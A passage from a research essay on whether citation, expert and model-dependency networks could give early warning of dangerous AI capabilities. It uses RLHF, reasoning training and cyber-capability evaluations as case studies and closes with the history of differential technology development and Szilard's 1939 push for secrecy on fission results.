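| The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | Habryka |

All of these are guesses, and Christiano is judging his own work. The first row also covers a different question from the other two. One researcher's absence might cause a delay of only a few days because colleagues would take over, even if the method were very important.

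Much of the disagreement is about who would have developed RLHF otherwise. Christiano thought somebody would certainly have developed it eventually, and that the OpenAI team he credits with ChatGPT would have developed it or something just as good. Habryka replied that this team's leader, John Schulman, was partly motivated by safety, and that no capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own version except Anthropic, whose staff overlapped with OpenAI's. Habryka's reply overlooks DeepMind, which in September 2022 described a chatbot trained with human feedback. But DeepMind's work wasn't an independent discovery either, because its team included Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models.

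Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no net difference, and that if they wouldn't have, its boost to capabilities made it harmful overall. Christiano answered that doing something sooner still matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but developing RLHF sooner brings forward the harm as well as the benefits. If RLHF arrived two years early, safety researchers had two more years to study it, but companies also had that time to sell it. A citation network doesn't show how much sooner RLHF arrived or which group made better use of the extra time.

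### From written-out steps to reasoning models

The second line of research began in January 2022, when Google researchers reported that large language models solve more problems if the examples in the prompt show intermediate steps. For a question about how many apples remain after two sales, the examples would show each subtraction before the answer. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, helps because the model can use its earlier steps when it writes the next one.

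The technique raised the score of Google's largest model on a set of school mathematics problems from about 18% to 57%. Small models gained little or nothing, so this improvement also depended on scale.

Researchers then trained models on their own successful reasoning. In a simple version from 2022, researchers have a model attempt many problems, then train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. Each correct attempt scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0, for an average of 0.25. Training makes the two correct attempts more likely, because they scored 0.75 above the average, and makes the other six slightly less likely.

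Reasoning training differs from RLHF mainly in where the reward comes from. RLHF uses a learned prediction of what people would like, which can be wrong. Reasoning training can instead reward a model for reaching a known solution or writing a program that passes its tests, so the model can train on a huge number of attempts without anyone judging them.

OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. O1 solved 74% of the problems on a competitive US mathematics exam, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI published few details of the training, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published its training method. An experimental version that learned without human-written examples of reasoning improved from 15.6% to 71% on the same exam during training.

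### Tracing skill at cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested AI models since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time by the end of 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

AISI also measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long human experts need. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The revision raises the growth in a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times.

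Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, also found rapid growth, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Uncertainty is largest for long tasks because AISI's set includes only six that take an expert eight hours or more.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, because of its cyber abilities. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model), reports a score of 100% on the public benchmark Cybench, which can therefore no longer measure improvement.

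Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined results from about fifteen benchmarks, including some reported in several companies' system cards. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On one test of complete operations, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% and Mythos Preview scored 29.2%.

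AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing complete attacks. A later version of Mythos Preview solved one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported results on a much better defended range, where AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

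AISI tested these models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

### How much of the gain came from reasoning training?

None of these evaluators estimates what percentage of the improvement came from reasoning training. AISI's fast trend starts with the first reasoning models, which suggests that the training contributed, but during the same period companies were also using more computing power, collecting more programming data and training models to work as agents. The revision from 8 months to 4.7 doesn't show how much reasoning training contributed either, because it compares two estimates made three months apart rather than the periods before and after reasoning training.

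AISI measures time horizons with a simple set of agent tools and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Better tools and higher token limits therefore can't explain much of the trend in time horizons, which must come mostly from the models themselves. But the models differ in size, data and training, and AISI's results don't separate their effects.

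Outside that restricted test, token budgets matter a great deal. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about 8% of AISI's tasks that they had otherwise failed. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so computing power and training seem to reinforce each other. AISI says it can't precisely separate the agent tools' contribution from the model's.

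| Possible cause | Evidence | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | AISI's fast trend begins in late 2024, with the first reasoning models | Unknown |
| Programming and security training | Conflicting accounts of how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview | Unknown |
| Agent tools | Can't explain much of the time-horizon trend, since AISI keeps them simple | Unknown elsewhere |
| Computing power during the test | About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens | Measured only for particular tasks and budgets |
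| Larger models and more pretraining | Companies changed these at the same time as other training | Unknown |

Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on security tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news report, says that it didn't and that the model's security skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. In the essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a researcher who admits to having no inside information suspects that it did. The researcher argues that large jumps in one skill usually come from training directly on that skill, and that security suits such training because a computer can easily check whether an attempt succeeded.

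The news report's account is probably better founded, since the essay is openly speculative, but the difference still matters to a funder. If the report is right, ordinary work on programming and reasoning made the model dangerous, and slowing that work would block many useful applications. If the essay is right, a company's choice of training tasks was decisive, and a citation network has no node for that choice.

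The Cybench score doesn't show how much reasoning helped the model. Anthropic ran the test with extended reasoning mode turned off, but gave the model a separate tool for thinking between actions. Even without that tool, the model could have benefited from what it learned during reasoning training.

There is a deeper problem with asking for percentages, because the contributions may depend on one another. Suppose a model had these success rates:

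| | Simple agent tools | Better agent tools |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning training | 5% | 10% |
| With reasoning training | 15% | 50% |

The total gain is 45 percentage points. Reasoning training contributes 10 of them (22%) if it comes before the tools, and 40 (89%) if it comes after. Both figures are correct, so even perfect data would not give a single share for reasoning training.

The more useful question is what would happen without reasoning training. A developer could still answer it by retraining the model without that step, but outside evaluators can't because they receive finished models.

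### What a network would have shown at each date

| Date | Event | What a citation network could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Preference-learning paper | A new method for games and simulated robots |
| 2019–2021 | Survey, summarisation work and B-Pref | One branch on learning agents and a newer one on language |
| Early 2022 | InstructGPT and chain-of-thought prompting | Two ways to get better answers from large language models |
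| September 2024 | o1 | Little about the training method, since OpenAI published few details |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | A public method for training on checkable problems |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Test results, but not the training that produced them |

In January 2025, a forecaster could have named reasoning training as an important upstream method, which would have given about 15 months of useful lead time before Mythos Preview. But the papers mostly reported gains in mathematics and programming, so the forecaster would have had to infer that the same training could improve cyberattacks. That inference required some knowledge of computer security but no citation link.

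The automated methods would have been slower. Under the Map of Science's 1,000-day rule, the first chain-of-thought paper couldn't help define a cluster until October 2024, a month after OpenAI previewed o1. The DeepSeek paper can't help define one until October 2027.

Citations to the 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had five years to accumulate before ChatGPT, so a slow citation-based method could have flagged it in time. A funder would still have had to decide whether a safety method that made chatbots more useful was good or bad news.

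### Labelling research as safe or dangerous

A language model could not reliably label each paper as safety or capabilities research from its stated purpose. The 2017 preference paper, for example, could fairly carry either label. Its introduction says that learning people's real goals would help address concerns about AI systems that pursue the wrong ones, and that better ways to specify goals would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

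Labelling a paper by the work that later built on it is no easier. Developers use human feedback to make chatbots more appealing and to train them to refuse dangerous requests. A network might record both uses as extensions of the same paper, and counting them wouldn't show which had the larger effect.

Safety benchmarks might offer a more objective way to label research, provided their scores measure something distinct from general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score per model. These scores captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

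| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts, as used in research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives helpful answers in conversation | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
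| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, several of the safety benchmarks are mostly capability tests. A company could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. The paper's title refers to this practice.

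MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena matter most for the dispute over RLHF because they measure roughly what RLHF trains a model to do, so a better score on either is weak evidence that a model has become safer. Ren and colleagues make a similar criticism of "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise AI systems that surpass them. They argue that the term increasingly refers to giving models feedback on their reasoning steps and improving their mathematics. Some work labelled as safety research may therefore belong to the same line of research as reasoning training.

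The study can't supply labels for individual papers, though. More capable models tend to score higher, but a method that raises the score doesn't necessarily raise capability. For example, although TruthfulQA scores normally rise with capability, a researcher could train a model to avoid misconceptions without making it better at anything else.

The sample is also small, with only 26 models. The 95% confidence interval for Chatbot Arena's 62% correlation runs from roughly 31% to 81%, so the true correlation could be below the 40% that Ren and colleagues treat as low. All the models came before o1, and the correlations could be different for reasoning models.

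A more direct test would be to apply a method to a model and measure the change in both scores. A method that greatly improved resistance to misuse but barely changed capability could reasonably be classed as safety research. This test would work for many safeguards, but not for skills that both attackers and defenders need.

For example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies and software maintainers so they could find and fix flaws before others obtained similar models. Epoch AI found that disclosures of serious vulnerabilities by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Some of that increase probably came from spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

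The same skill could do more good than harm if defenders have it for a year before attackers do, but the reverse could happen if attackers get it first or defenders are slow to install the fixes. Anyone labeling the research when it appears would have to predict which outcome will follow.

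## Maps of prerequisites drawn by experts and extracted from papers

A funder who wants to know what a capability needs could ask specialists to map its prerequisites, or use software to infer them from the text of papers, instead of relying on citations. Researchers have tried both, and others have traced the models and datasets that developers used to build particular AI systems.

### Asking experts what has to come first

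Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, a chapter first published as an article in 2021, propose looking for milestones whose achievement warns that much else will soon be possible. They call these milestones canaries, after the birds that coal miners used to detect bad air. Their method has three steps:

1. Interview experts about what current methods can't do, and turn each limitation into a milestone.
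2. Have experts connect the milestones with arrows. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows progress on B.
3. Pick out milestones with many outgoing arrows, and bottlenecks that restrict access to something important.

Interviewees answer questions only about what they know from their own work. Machine learning researchers know where the methods they use every day fail, but they have no special knowledge of the path to human-level AI. To study voter manipulation, Cremer and Whittlestone would interview people who run online influence campaigns. These people might report that targets stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a bot, which would make better language skills a milestone. This approach starts from a particular harm and a particular kind of user, which a useful forecast must do.

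Their more detailed illustration concerns "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that performs at the level of an average adult on the cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. The milestones came from interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. But Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, and they describe the result as far from definitive. They suggest three canaries:

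| Canary | What it was expected to unlock | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Variable binding and disentangled representations | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory | Models write grammatical text and prove new theorems, but it is unclear how far they rely on this ability |
| Flexible memory | Learning continually, learning from changing data, revising old interpretations | Models can consult notes and long documents, but developers mostly still change the model itself by retraining it |
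| Positing unobservables, such as number or intention | Reasoning about causes | Models discuss intentions and causes fluently in text, though the milestone was about interpreting scenes |

Variable binding means keeping track of which thing fills which role, such as who gave the book to whom, so that the same rule works when the names change. A disentangled representation keeps features such as colour and shape separate.

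Models can now do much of what the canaries were supposed to unlock, so the experts were right that these abilities mattered. It is much less clear that the canaries would have given any warning. The chapter gives no test for variable binding, and developers mostly improved models' grammar and mathematics by training larger Transformers on more text and then adding reasoning training. The models may have learned variable binding along the way, but researchers could have confirmed this only by examining a trained model, which would already have had the abilities the canary was meant to predict.

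Flexible memory is a worse problem for the map, at least for someone worried about cyberattacks. AI systems now break into well-defended test networks, although most of them still retain little from one use to the next. A forecaster who waited for this canary would have been too late. The map was about high-level machine intelligence and not hacking, so this isn't quite a failed prediction, but it does show that milestones toward general intelligence are a poor substitute for a separate map of each dangerous capability.

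It is also difficult to build a map from the limitations of current models, because an expert who can say that they reason badly may not know whether fixing this takes a new idea or just a bigger model. If a bigger model is enough, no research milestone has to come first.

An illustration by two people isn't a fair test of a method that relies on groups of experts debating the arrows. Cremer and Whittlestone say that researchers can establish the method's accuracy only by using it and tracking its predictions. They also acknowledge that it assumes some time will pass between a canary and what follows, and that progress after a canary could sometimes be very rapid.

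### Required together or interchangeable

Suppose a map has arrows from A and B to C. Stopping A stops C if C needs both, but not if either one is enough, because researchers can then use B. The map looks the same in both cases unless somebody marks the difference.

The difference also affects delays. If C follows as soon as its requirements are met, then:

C needs both: date of C = the later of the two dates

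C needs either: date of C = the earlier of the two dates

Suppose A would arrive in 2027 and B in 2029:

| What happens to A | C arrives if it needs both | C arrives if it needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2029 | 2027 |
| One-year delay | 2029 | 2028 |
| Four-year delay | 2031 | 2029 |
| Stopped for good | Never | 2029 |

Suppose B will arrive two years after A. If C needs both, delaying A by a year doesn't delay C, because C has to wait for B anyway. If C needs only one of them, delaying A by a year delays C by a year, but delaying A for longer can't delay C by more than two years, because B will be available by then.

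Real capabilities would probably combine these patterns. If C needs A and either B1 or B2, a funder could block C by stopping A, or by stopping both B1 and B2. Counting arrows wouldn't reveal this, because B1 might have twenty outgoing arrows and A only one, even though C can be reached without B1 but not without A.

Someone who only wants a warning needs the same information. If either A or B is enough for C, a forecaster who watches only A will get no warning when B leads to C. If C needs both, a warning based on A alone is a false alarm until B arrives too.

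Cremer and Whittlestone partly deal with this by asking experts to look for milestones that lead to others "not accessed by an alternative pathway". But an arrow that means only "allows progress" doesn't show whether there are alternatives, and experts can rule out only the ones they have thought of. An expert in 2019 who believed that a system needed built-in variable binding to master grammar would have marked a bottleneck, but larger Transformers then provided a way around it.

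### Extracting descent from a million papers

Software can cover far more research than a workshop can. For Intern-Atlas, Wu and colleagues processed 1,030,314 AI papers from 1965 to 2025 and produced 9,410,201 typed links. Main path analysis, which they cite as a forerunner, treats all citations alike, but they wanted to identify the purpose of each one.

The team began with 247 well-known methods chosen by hand. A language model then searched the papers for more names, and the team kept a name if it appeared in the method sections of at least three papers and one of the authors approved it. This gave 8,155 methods. The team also listed alternative names, so that "Transformer" and "vanilla Transformer" would lead to the same node.

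Next, the language model read each paper's introduction and method section, together with the titles and abstracts of its references, and assigned every reference one of seven types:

| Type | Meaning | Counted as descent? | Did the new method need the old one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends | Adds a capability or component to it | Yes | Usually |
| Improves | Makes part of it better without changing its core | Yes | Usually |
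| Replaces | Swaps an essential component for a different mechanism | Yes | Often not |
| Adapts | Moves it to a new field, task or kind of data | Yes | Usually |
| Uses component | Reuses it as a supporting part | No | Often, unless another part would do |
| Compares | Uses it as a rival in tests | No | No |
| Background | Mentions it for context | No | No |

The last column is a rough guess at what each link type implies and isn't part of Intern-Atlas. It shows that descending from a method is different from needing it. The Transformer replaced recurrence, so a "replaces" link would make recurrent networks its ancestor, even though it worked without them. It also used layer normalization, but the search for ancestors ignores "uses component" links. Leaving out components is reasonable for a history of ideas, but a funder looking for bottlenecks would want them included. The "replaces" links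 could still help the funder, because each one suggests that the older method had an alternative.

For every link except background ones, the model also had to quote the passage describing which problem the new method solved and how. A program discarded links whose quotations didn't match the paper or whose dates were in the wrong order. This check catches invented quotations, but not papers that describe their own origins inaccurately.

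### How well the extracted chains match the surveys

To test the graph, Wu and colleagues extracted the history of methods described in each of 30 influential survey papers. A language model drafted the histories and researchers corrected them. The corrected histories contain 2,268 methods, 1,462 relations and 133 chains of descent.

Intern-Atlas contained 91.0% of the methods. For 89.7% of the relations, it had a path from the earlier method to the later one, and 92.0% of those paths had the right meaning. About 83% of the surveys' relations (0.897 × 0.92) were therefore present and correct. When rebuilding whole chains from a single starting method, the team's search program recovered 84.8% of the methods and 79.0% of the steps between neighbouring methods. The best simpler search program recovered 44.9% and 23.2%.

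These are good results for reconstructing known history. But the surveys cover methods that succeeded, and their authors wrote with hindsight. Also, the test measures recall but not precision, since it doesn't count how many of the 9.4 million links a specialist would reject.

The link types are less reliable than the chains. The language model that built the graph assigned the correct type only 70.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for a stronger model the team used for auditing. If errors were independent, all four links in a four-step chain would have the right type about 25% of the time with the weaker model and 75% with the stronger one. Many of the mistakes, such as confusing "extends" with "improves", are probably harmless for tracing how methods descend from one another. Mistaking "replaces" for "uses component" would be much worse for a funder, because it could make a superseded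 method look like a requirement.

One of the team's own examples includes a mistake of this kind. The correct chain is five image-recognition networks, VGG → ResNet → ResNeXt → ConvNeXt → ConvNeXt V2. The search program found all five in order but put Caffe before VGG. Caffe is a software package for training neural networks, so it was a tool for the work and not the source of the idea behind VGG.

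Two of the construction rules also make the graph less suitable for early warning. A new method that isn't on the hand-picked list can't become a node until three papers use it. The search also gives full weight to links that span one to three years but a weight of only 0.3 to a link that spans 15 years, so slow contributions like the ones that Project Hindsight left out are harder to find.

Wu and colleagues built Intern-Atlas to help AI systems do research, not to warn of danger. It does this partly by listing unsolved problems and proposing ways to solve them. In blind comparisons, experts preferred its proposals 88% of the time over those the same system produced without any literature. Cremer and Whittlestone worried that their expert maps might speed up AI by improving the field's research plans, which is what Intern-Atlas is meant to do. A funder who published a detailed map of what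 a dangerous capability still lacks would risk speeding up its development in the same way.

### Links that record rivals

A different team, Wu and colleagues, released LINEAGE in November 2026. Its links record only experimental baselines, a relation that Intern-Atlas would usually label "compares" and leave out of the line of descent.

Suppose a paper introduces a new training algorithm, uses layer normalization and reports that it beats an older algorithm called Adam. LINEAGE would link Adam to the new paper and leave out layer normalization. Without Adam, the researchers could still have invented their algorithm and compared it with something else.

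The name "lineage" is therefore misleading for anyone tracing prerequisites, but the links could help identify alternatives. Researchers usually compare methods that do the same job, so the methods compared with a given one may be able to replace it. If a funder were considering holding back one method and LINEAGE showed that it is routinely compared with ten others, the funder should expect researchers to switch to one of those. Someone would still have to check the scores, since a method that always performs much worse is a poor substitute.

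LINEAGE covers 121,048 papers from 17 leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, and its network connects 67,502 of them through 164,948 links. It starts too late to include the Transformer paper and leaves out technical reports that companies publish themselves. Popular baselines connected so many papers that the searches became uninformative, so the team cut some links to split the largest groups into smaller ones. That makes sense for a test of search engines, but it removes connections around the most widely used methods. Wu and colleagues warn against treating the graphs as complete maps of scientific influence.

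### Tracing what went into a model

AI systems depend on other models as well as on papers, because developers now use existing models to write training examples, filter web pages, transcribe documents and judge answers. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min traced these dependencies in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (June 2026) for four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3.

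The ModSleuth system uses an AI agent to read a release's technical reports, web pages and code. It lists every model and dataset that contributed to the release, then repeats the search for each of those. A dependency is "direct" if it affected the model's training, including through a filter that chose the data. It is "indirect" if it only influenced the developers' decisions, for example through an evaluation.

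The finished graph has 9,112 links between 2,526 items, of which 1,443 are datasets and 1,083 are models. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 has 409 items upstream of it, some eight steps away. Most of the links are not upstream of any of the four releases, because the graph also includes relatives such as earlier models in the same families. The team counted 1,654 verified links that are upstream of a release. Only 28 of these record one model being built directly from another's weights, while 350 record operations on training data, such as generating or filtering it.

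Some chains were hard to see from any single document. SmolLM3's training data included FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. A classifier trained on ratings from Meta's Llama 3 selected those pages, but SmolLM3's own description doesn't name Llama as a source. DR Tulu's main paper says that OpenAI models generated its training data, but an appendix mentions data from another system, ScholarQA, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by default. Adhikesaven and colleagues report that even the developers hadn't known about some of the dependencies the study found.

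These links are closer to real dependencies than citations are, because the upstream item went into the product or shaped its development. But they don't show that the item was necessary. The Allen Institute rebuilt a published recipe for mathematical training data using Alibaba's Qwen3 in place of Llama, which suggests that the two were interchangeable for that purpose. A graph of the original recipe alone would have made Llama look essential.

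No complete list of links exists to check ModSleuth's results against. The researchers tried to make one by hand, but after many hours on a single model they still didn't have a reasonably complete graph. They therefore used another AI model to check each link against its evidence. That model comes from the same family as the one ModSleuth uses, so the two could make the same mistakes.

### What the audit owes to documentation

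ModSleuth can find only what developers wrote down and released. Training code was the sole evidence for 23.5% of the links in the full graph. The Olmo 3 paper, for example, mentions that Qwen3-32B judged answers, but only the training scripts, which the Allen Institute also released, show that it did so in one kind of reinforcement learning, for prompts that had no checkable answer.

Such details would be very hard to recover by inspecting the finished model. A filter that removed half the training data may leave little or no trace in the model's weights.

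The counts therefore partly measure openness. Olmo 3 Instruct has 409 known items upstream, SmolLM3's base model has 78 and DR Tulu has 17. Some of the difference arises because Olmo 3 went through more stages of training, but a developer can also shorten its list by publishing less. Adhikesaven and colleagues call their graph a lower bound and expect the undercount to be largest for closed models. The systems with the strongest known cyber abilities, including Mythos Preview, are closed, so a similar audit of them would find only what the companies had chosen to disclose.

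### Methods that laboratories keep secret

Companies have been disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored major AI developers on what they make public. The average was 40 out of 100, markedly lower than the year before (Stanford University, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, 2025). Disclosure about how companies build their models varies widely. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points for it as the other nine (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

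The index is only an indirect measure of secret research, because a company also loses points for silence about other matters, such as energy and water use. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* says ten companies disclose none of the key information on those two subjects. It also notes that openness doesn't guarantee transparency. A developer can let anyone download a model without explaining how it was made.

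*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tries to separate the effects of scale, advances that all developers share, and proprietary techniques. It finds that proprietary and shared advances contributed about equally in smaller models that perform as well as much larger ones, and that proprietary techniques mattered less at the frontier.

This is mildly reassuring for forecasts of the most capable models, because computing power is easier to observe from outside than a training method. But it is harder to predict when a dangerous capability will become cheap, since about half of that progress may come from work that doesn't appear in any network. The estimate also doesn't show which techniques were responsible. And if a secret method works better with more computing power, as the Transformer did, a statistical analysis could attribute some of its benefit to scale.

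Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that leading companies may be able to keep innovations in algorithms or data from spreading, but argue that as long as some progress is shared, developers with small budgets will eventually reach any fixed level of capability. The map would then eventually gain the missing node, but with the wrong date. For reasoning training, it would show the date of DeepSeek's paper instead of the date of OpenAI's earlier model.

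Until then, a missing node can make a capability look easier or harder to reach than it is. If the capability needs both a published method A and a secret method H, a map built from papers will suggest that A is enough. If H is instead an alternative to A, the map will make A look like a bottleneck even though at least one company can already do without it.

### Reference lists that language models help to write

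The citations that do appear may also become less informative as researchers use language models to find references. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), Algaba, Holst and colleagues gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, venue and abstract of 10,000 papers. They asked it to suggest as many references as each paper had, 274,951 in all.

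Only 40% to 50% of the suggestions matched a real publication in their database. Of those, about 90% were among the 10% most cited papers in their field and year, and over 60% were among the top 1%, more than twice the share in the references that the human authors had chosen.

For each paper, Algaba and colleagues compared the model's suggestions that matched real publications with an equal number of the paper's most cited human references, and the model's choices still had more citations. This partly addresses the concern that the model remembers famous titles better, so that its obscure suggestions failed the matching and were excluded. The model's choices were also about as close in topic to the paper as the human choices, so a busy author would have little reason to reject them.

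The experiment measured GPT-4o's suggestions rather than published reference lists. The model is old by the standards of late 2026 and had no search tool, whereas many researchers now use systems that look papers up. The size of the effect on real citations is therefore unknown.

Even a modest effect could matter for a forecast. Suppose that 30% of the references people choose are among the most-cited 1% of papers, and that 60% of the references a model suggests are. If authors took a quarter of their references from the model, the overall share would rise to 37.5%. The extra citations would go to well-known work at the expense of the little-cited papers where a forecaster hopes to find early signs. Sorting citations by type wouldn't fully solve this, because an author who accepts a suggested reference can also accept a plausible sentence explaining why it belongs there.

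The change would also weaken the evidence from backtests, because most of the citations used to backtest earlier forecasting methods date from before ChatGPT. If authors now choose references differently, a method that predicted well from the old reference lists may do worse on the new ones, and nobody will be able to measure how much worse until the forecast dates have passed.

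## Turning a warning into a decision to speed up or slow down research

Suppose that, despite these gaps, a network method flags a new training technique as likely to make AI much better at cyberattacks. A funder could delay work on the technique, pay for defences, test new models for the capability or try to prevent publication of the results. The choice depends mainly on how much harm or waste each option would cause if the warning were false, and on whether the funder could change the outcome if it were true.

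### When changing the order is feasible

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues conclude in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept* that foreseeing a technology's effects and changing when it arrives are both "sometimes viable". They also conclude that differential development can help even late in the spread of some harmful technologies.

Their main example is low-emission energy, which replaces fossil fuels. Co-author Sandberg adds in his own chapter, *Differential technology development*, that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped. Early buyers therefore made the technology cheaper for later ones. But solar power is an easy case because the harm from fossil fuels was already well documented, whereas a network warning concerns harm that hasn't happened yet.

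Sandberg thinks dangers are easier to anticipate when they come from a technology's defining feature, as in experiments that deliberately make a virus spread more easily. It also helps if the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. He is less hopeful about general-purpose technologies, which include most machine learning methods. Specialists can also miss a danger completely. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no reason to keep it secret. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project.

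Changing the timing of research is no easier. In Sandberg's examples, bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body can decide on a ban and enforce it. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning successfully, largely because there was little demand. The US government's attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s mostly failed, because code crosses borders easily. Sandberg says none of the bans he reviewed was completely effective.

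A machine learning method is more like encryption than cloning, since it is portable and many people want it. But training a very large model takes expensive and visible computing facilities, so a government would probably have a better chance of limiting the scale at which companies use a method than of limiting who knows about it.

### Objections to slowing research

The most common objection to slowing research is that competitors will carry on. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Governance and Geopolitics of Emerging Technology* (2026) warns that countries find it increasingly difficult to keep a technology to themselves, and that a country that moves too slowly may lose the advantages of being first. Even well-meaning competitors may go ahead by mistake. If 20 laboratories independently judge whether a dangerous method is safe to develop, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding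 that it is, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Sandberg points out that the same logic helps defences, because one willing funder can start a useful project even if all the others mistakenly turn it down.

Another objection is that research is too interconnected for anyone to hold back only the dangerous part. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that nobody could block a harmful technology permanently without ending all technological progress. He also thought that secrecy lasted "perhaps half a decade" at best. This is a strong argument against trying to suppress a technology permanently, but half a decade would be long enough for a funder who needs two years to prepare a defence.

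Researchers can often reach the same capability by another method, which may make the delay much shorter. The funder may also be wrong about the danger, in which case the delay holds up useful work and achieves nothing. Even if the funder is right, delay has a downside when the technology would have reduced other risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an extra year before superhuman AI might reduce total risk, but that a delay of centuries probably wouldn't, because other dangerous technologies could arrive in the meantime. It also argues that countries are unlikely to coordinate well enough to delay all the risky technologies at once.

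### Szilard's attempt to keep fission results secret

Physicists faced this decision in 1939, and one of them, the Hungarian Leo Szilard, was an unusually good forecaster. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the events from private papers and interviews. In 1933 Szilard began to wonder how to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He realised that a powerful chain reaction might be possible if some element gave off two neutrons when struck by one. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists share dangerous results only within Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

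In January 1939 Szilard learned that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. He knew at once to worry about whether fission released more neutrons. No citation network could have identified that result, because nobody had obtained it yet.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February 1939 | Szilard writes to Frédéric Joliot in Paris about possible secrecy |
| Mid-March 1939 | *Nature* publishes the French team's finding that fission releases neutrons |
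| 16 March 1939 | Physicists at Columbia University send the same finding to *Physical Review* |
| 31 March 1939 | Szilard's group formally asks the French to delay further publication |
| 7 April 1939 | Final exchange of cables: Joliot decides to publish |
| 22 April 1939 | *Nature* publishes the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission |
| September 1939 | War begins, and scientists in Britain, France and Germany start withholding results |
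| Spring 1940 | Columbia withholds its measurement of graphite |
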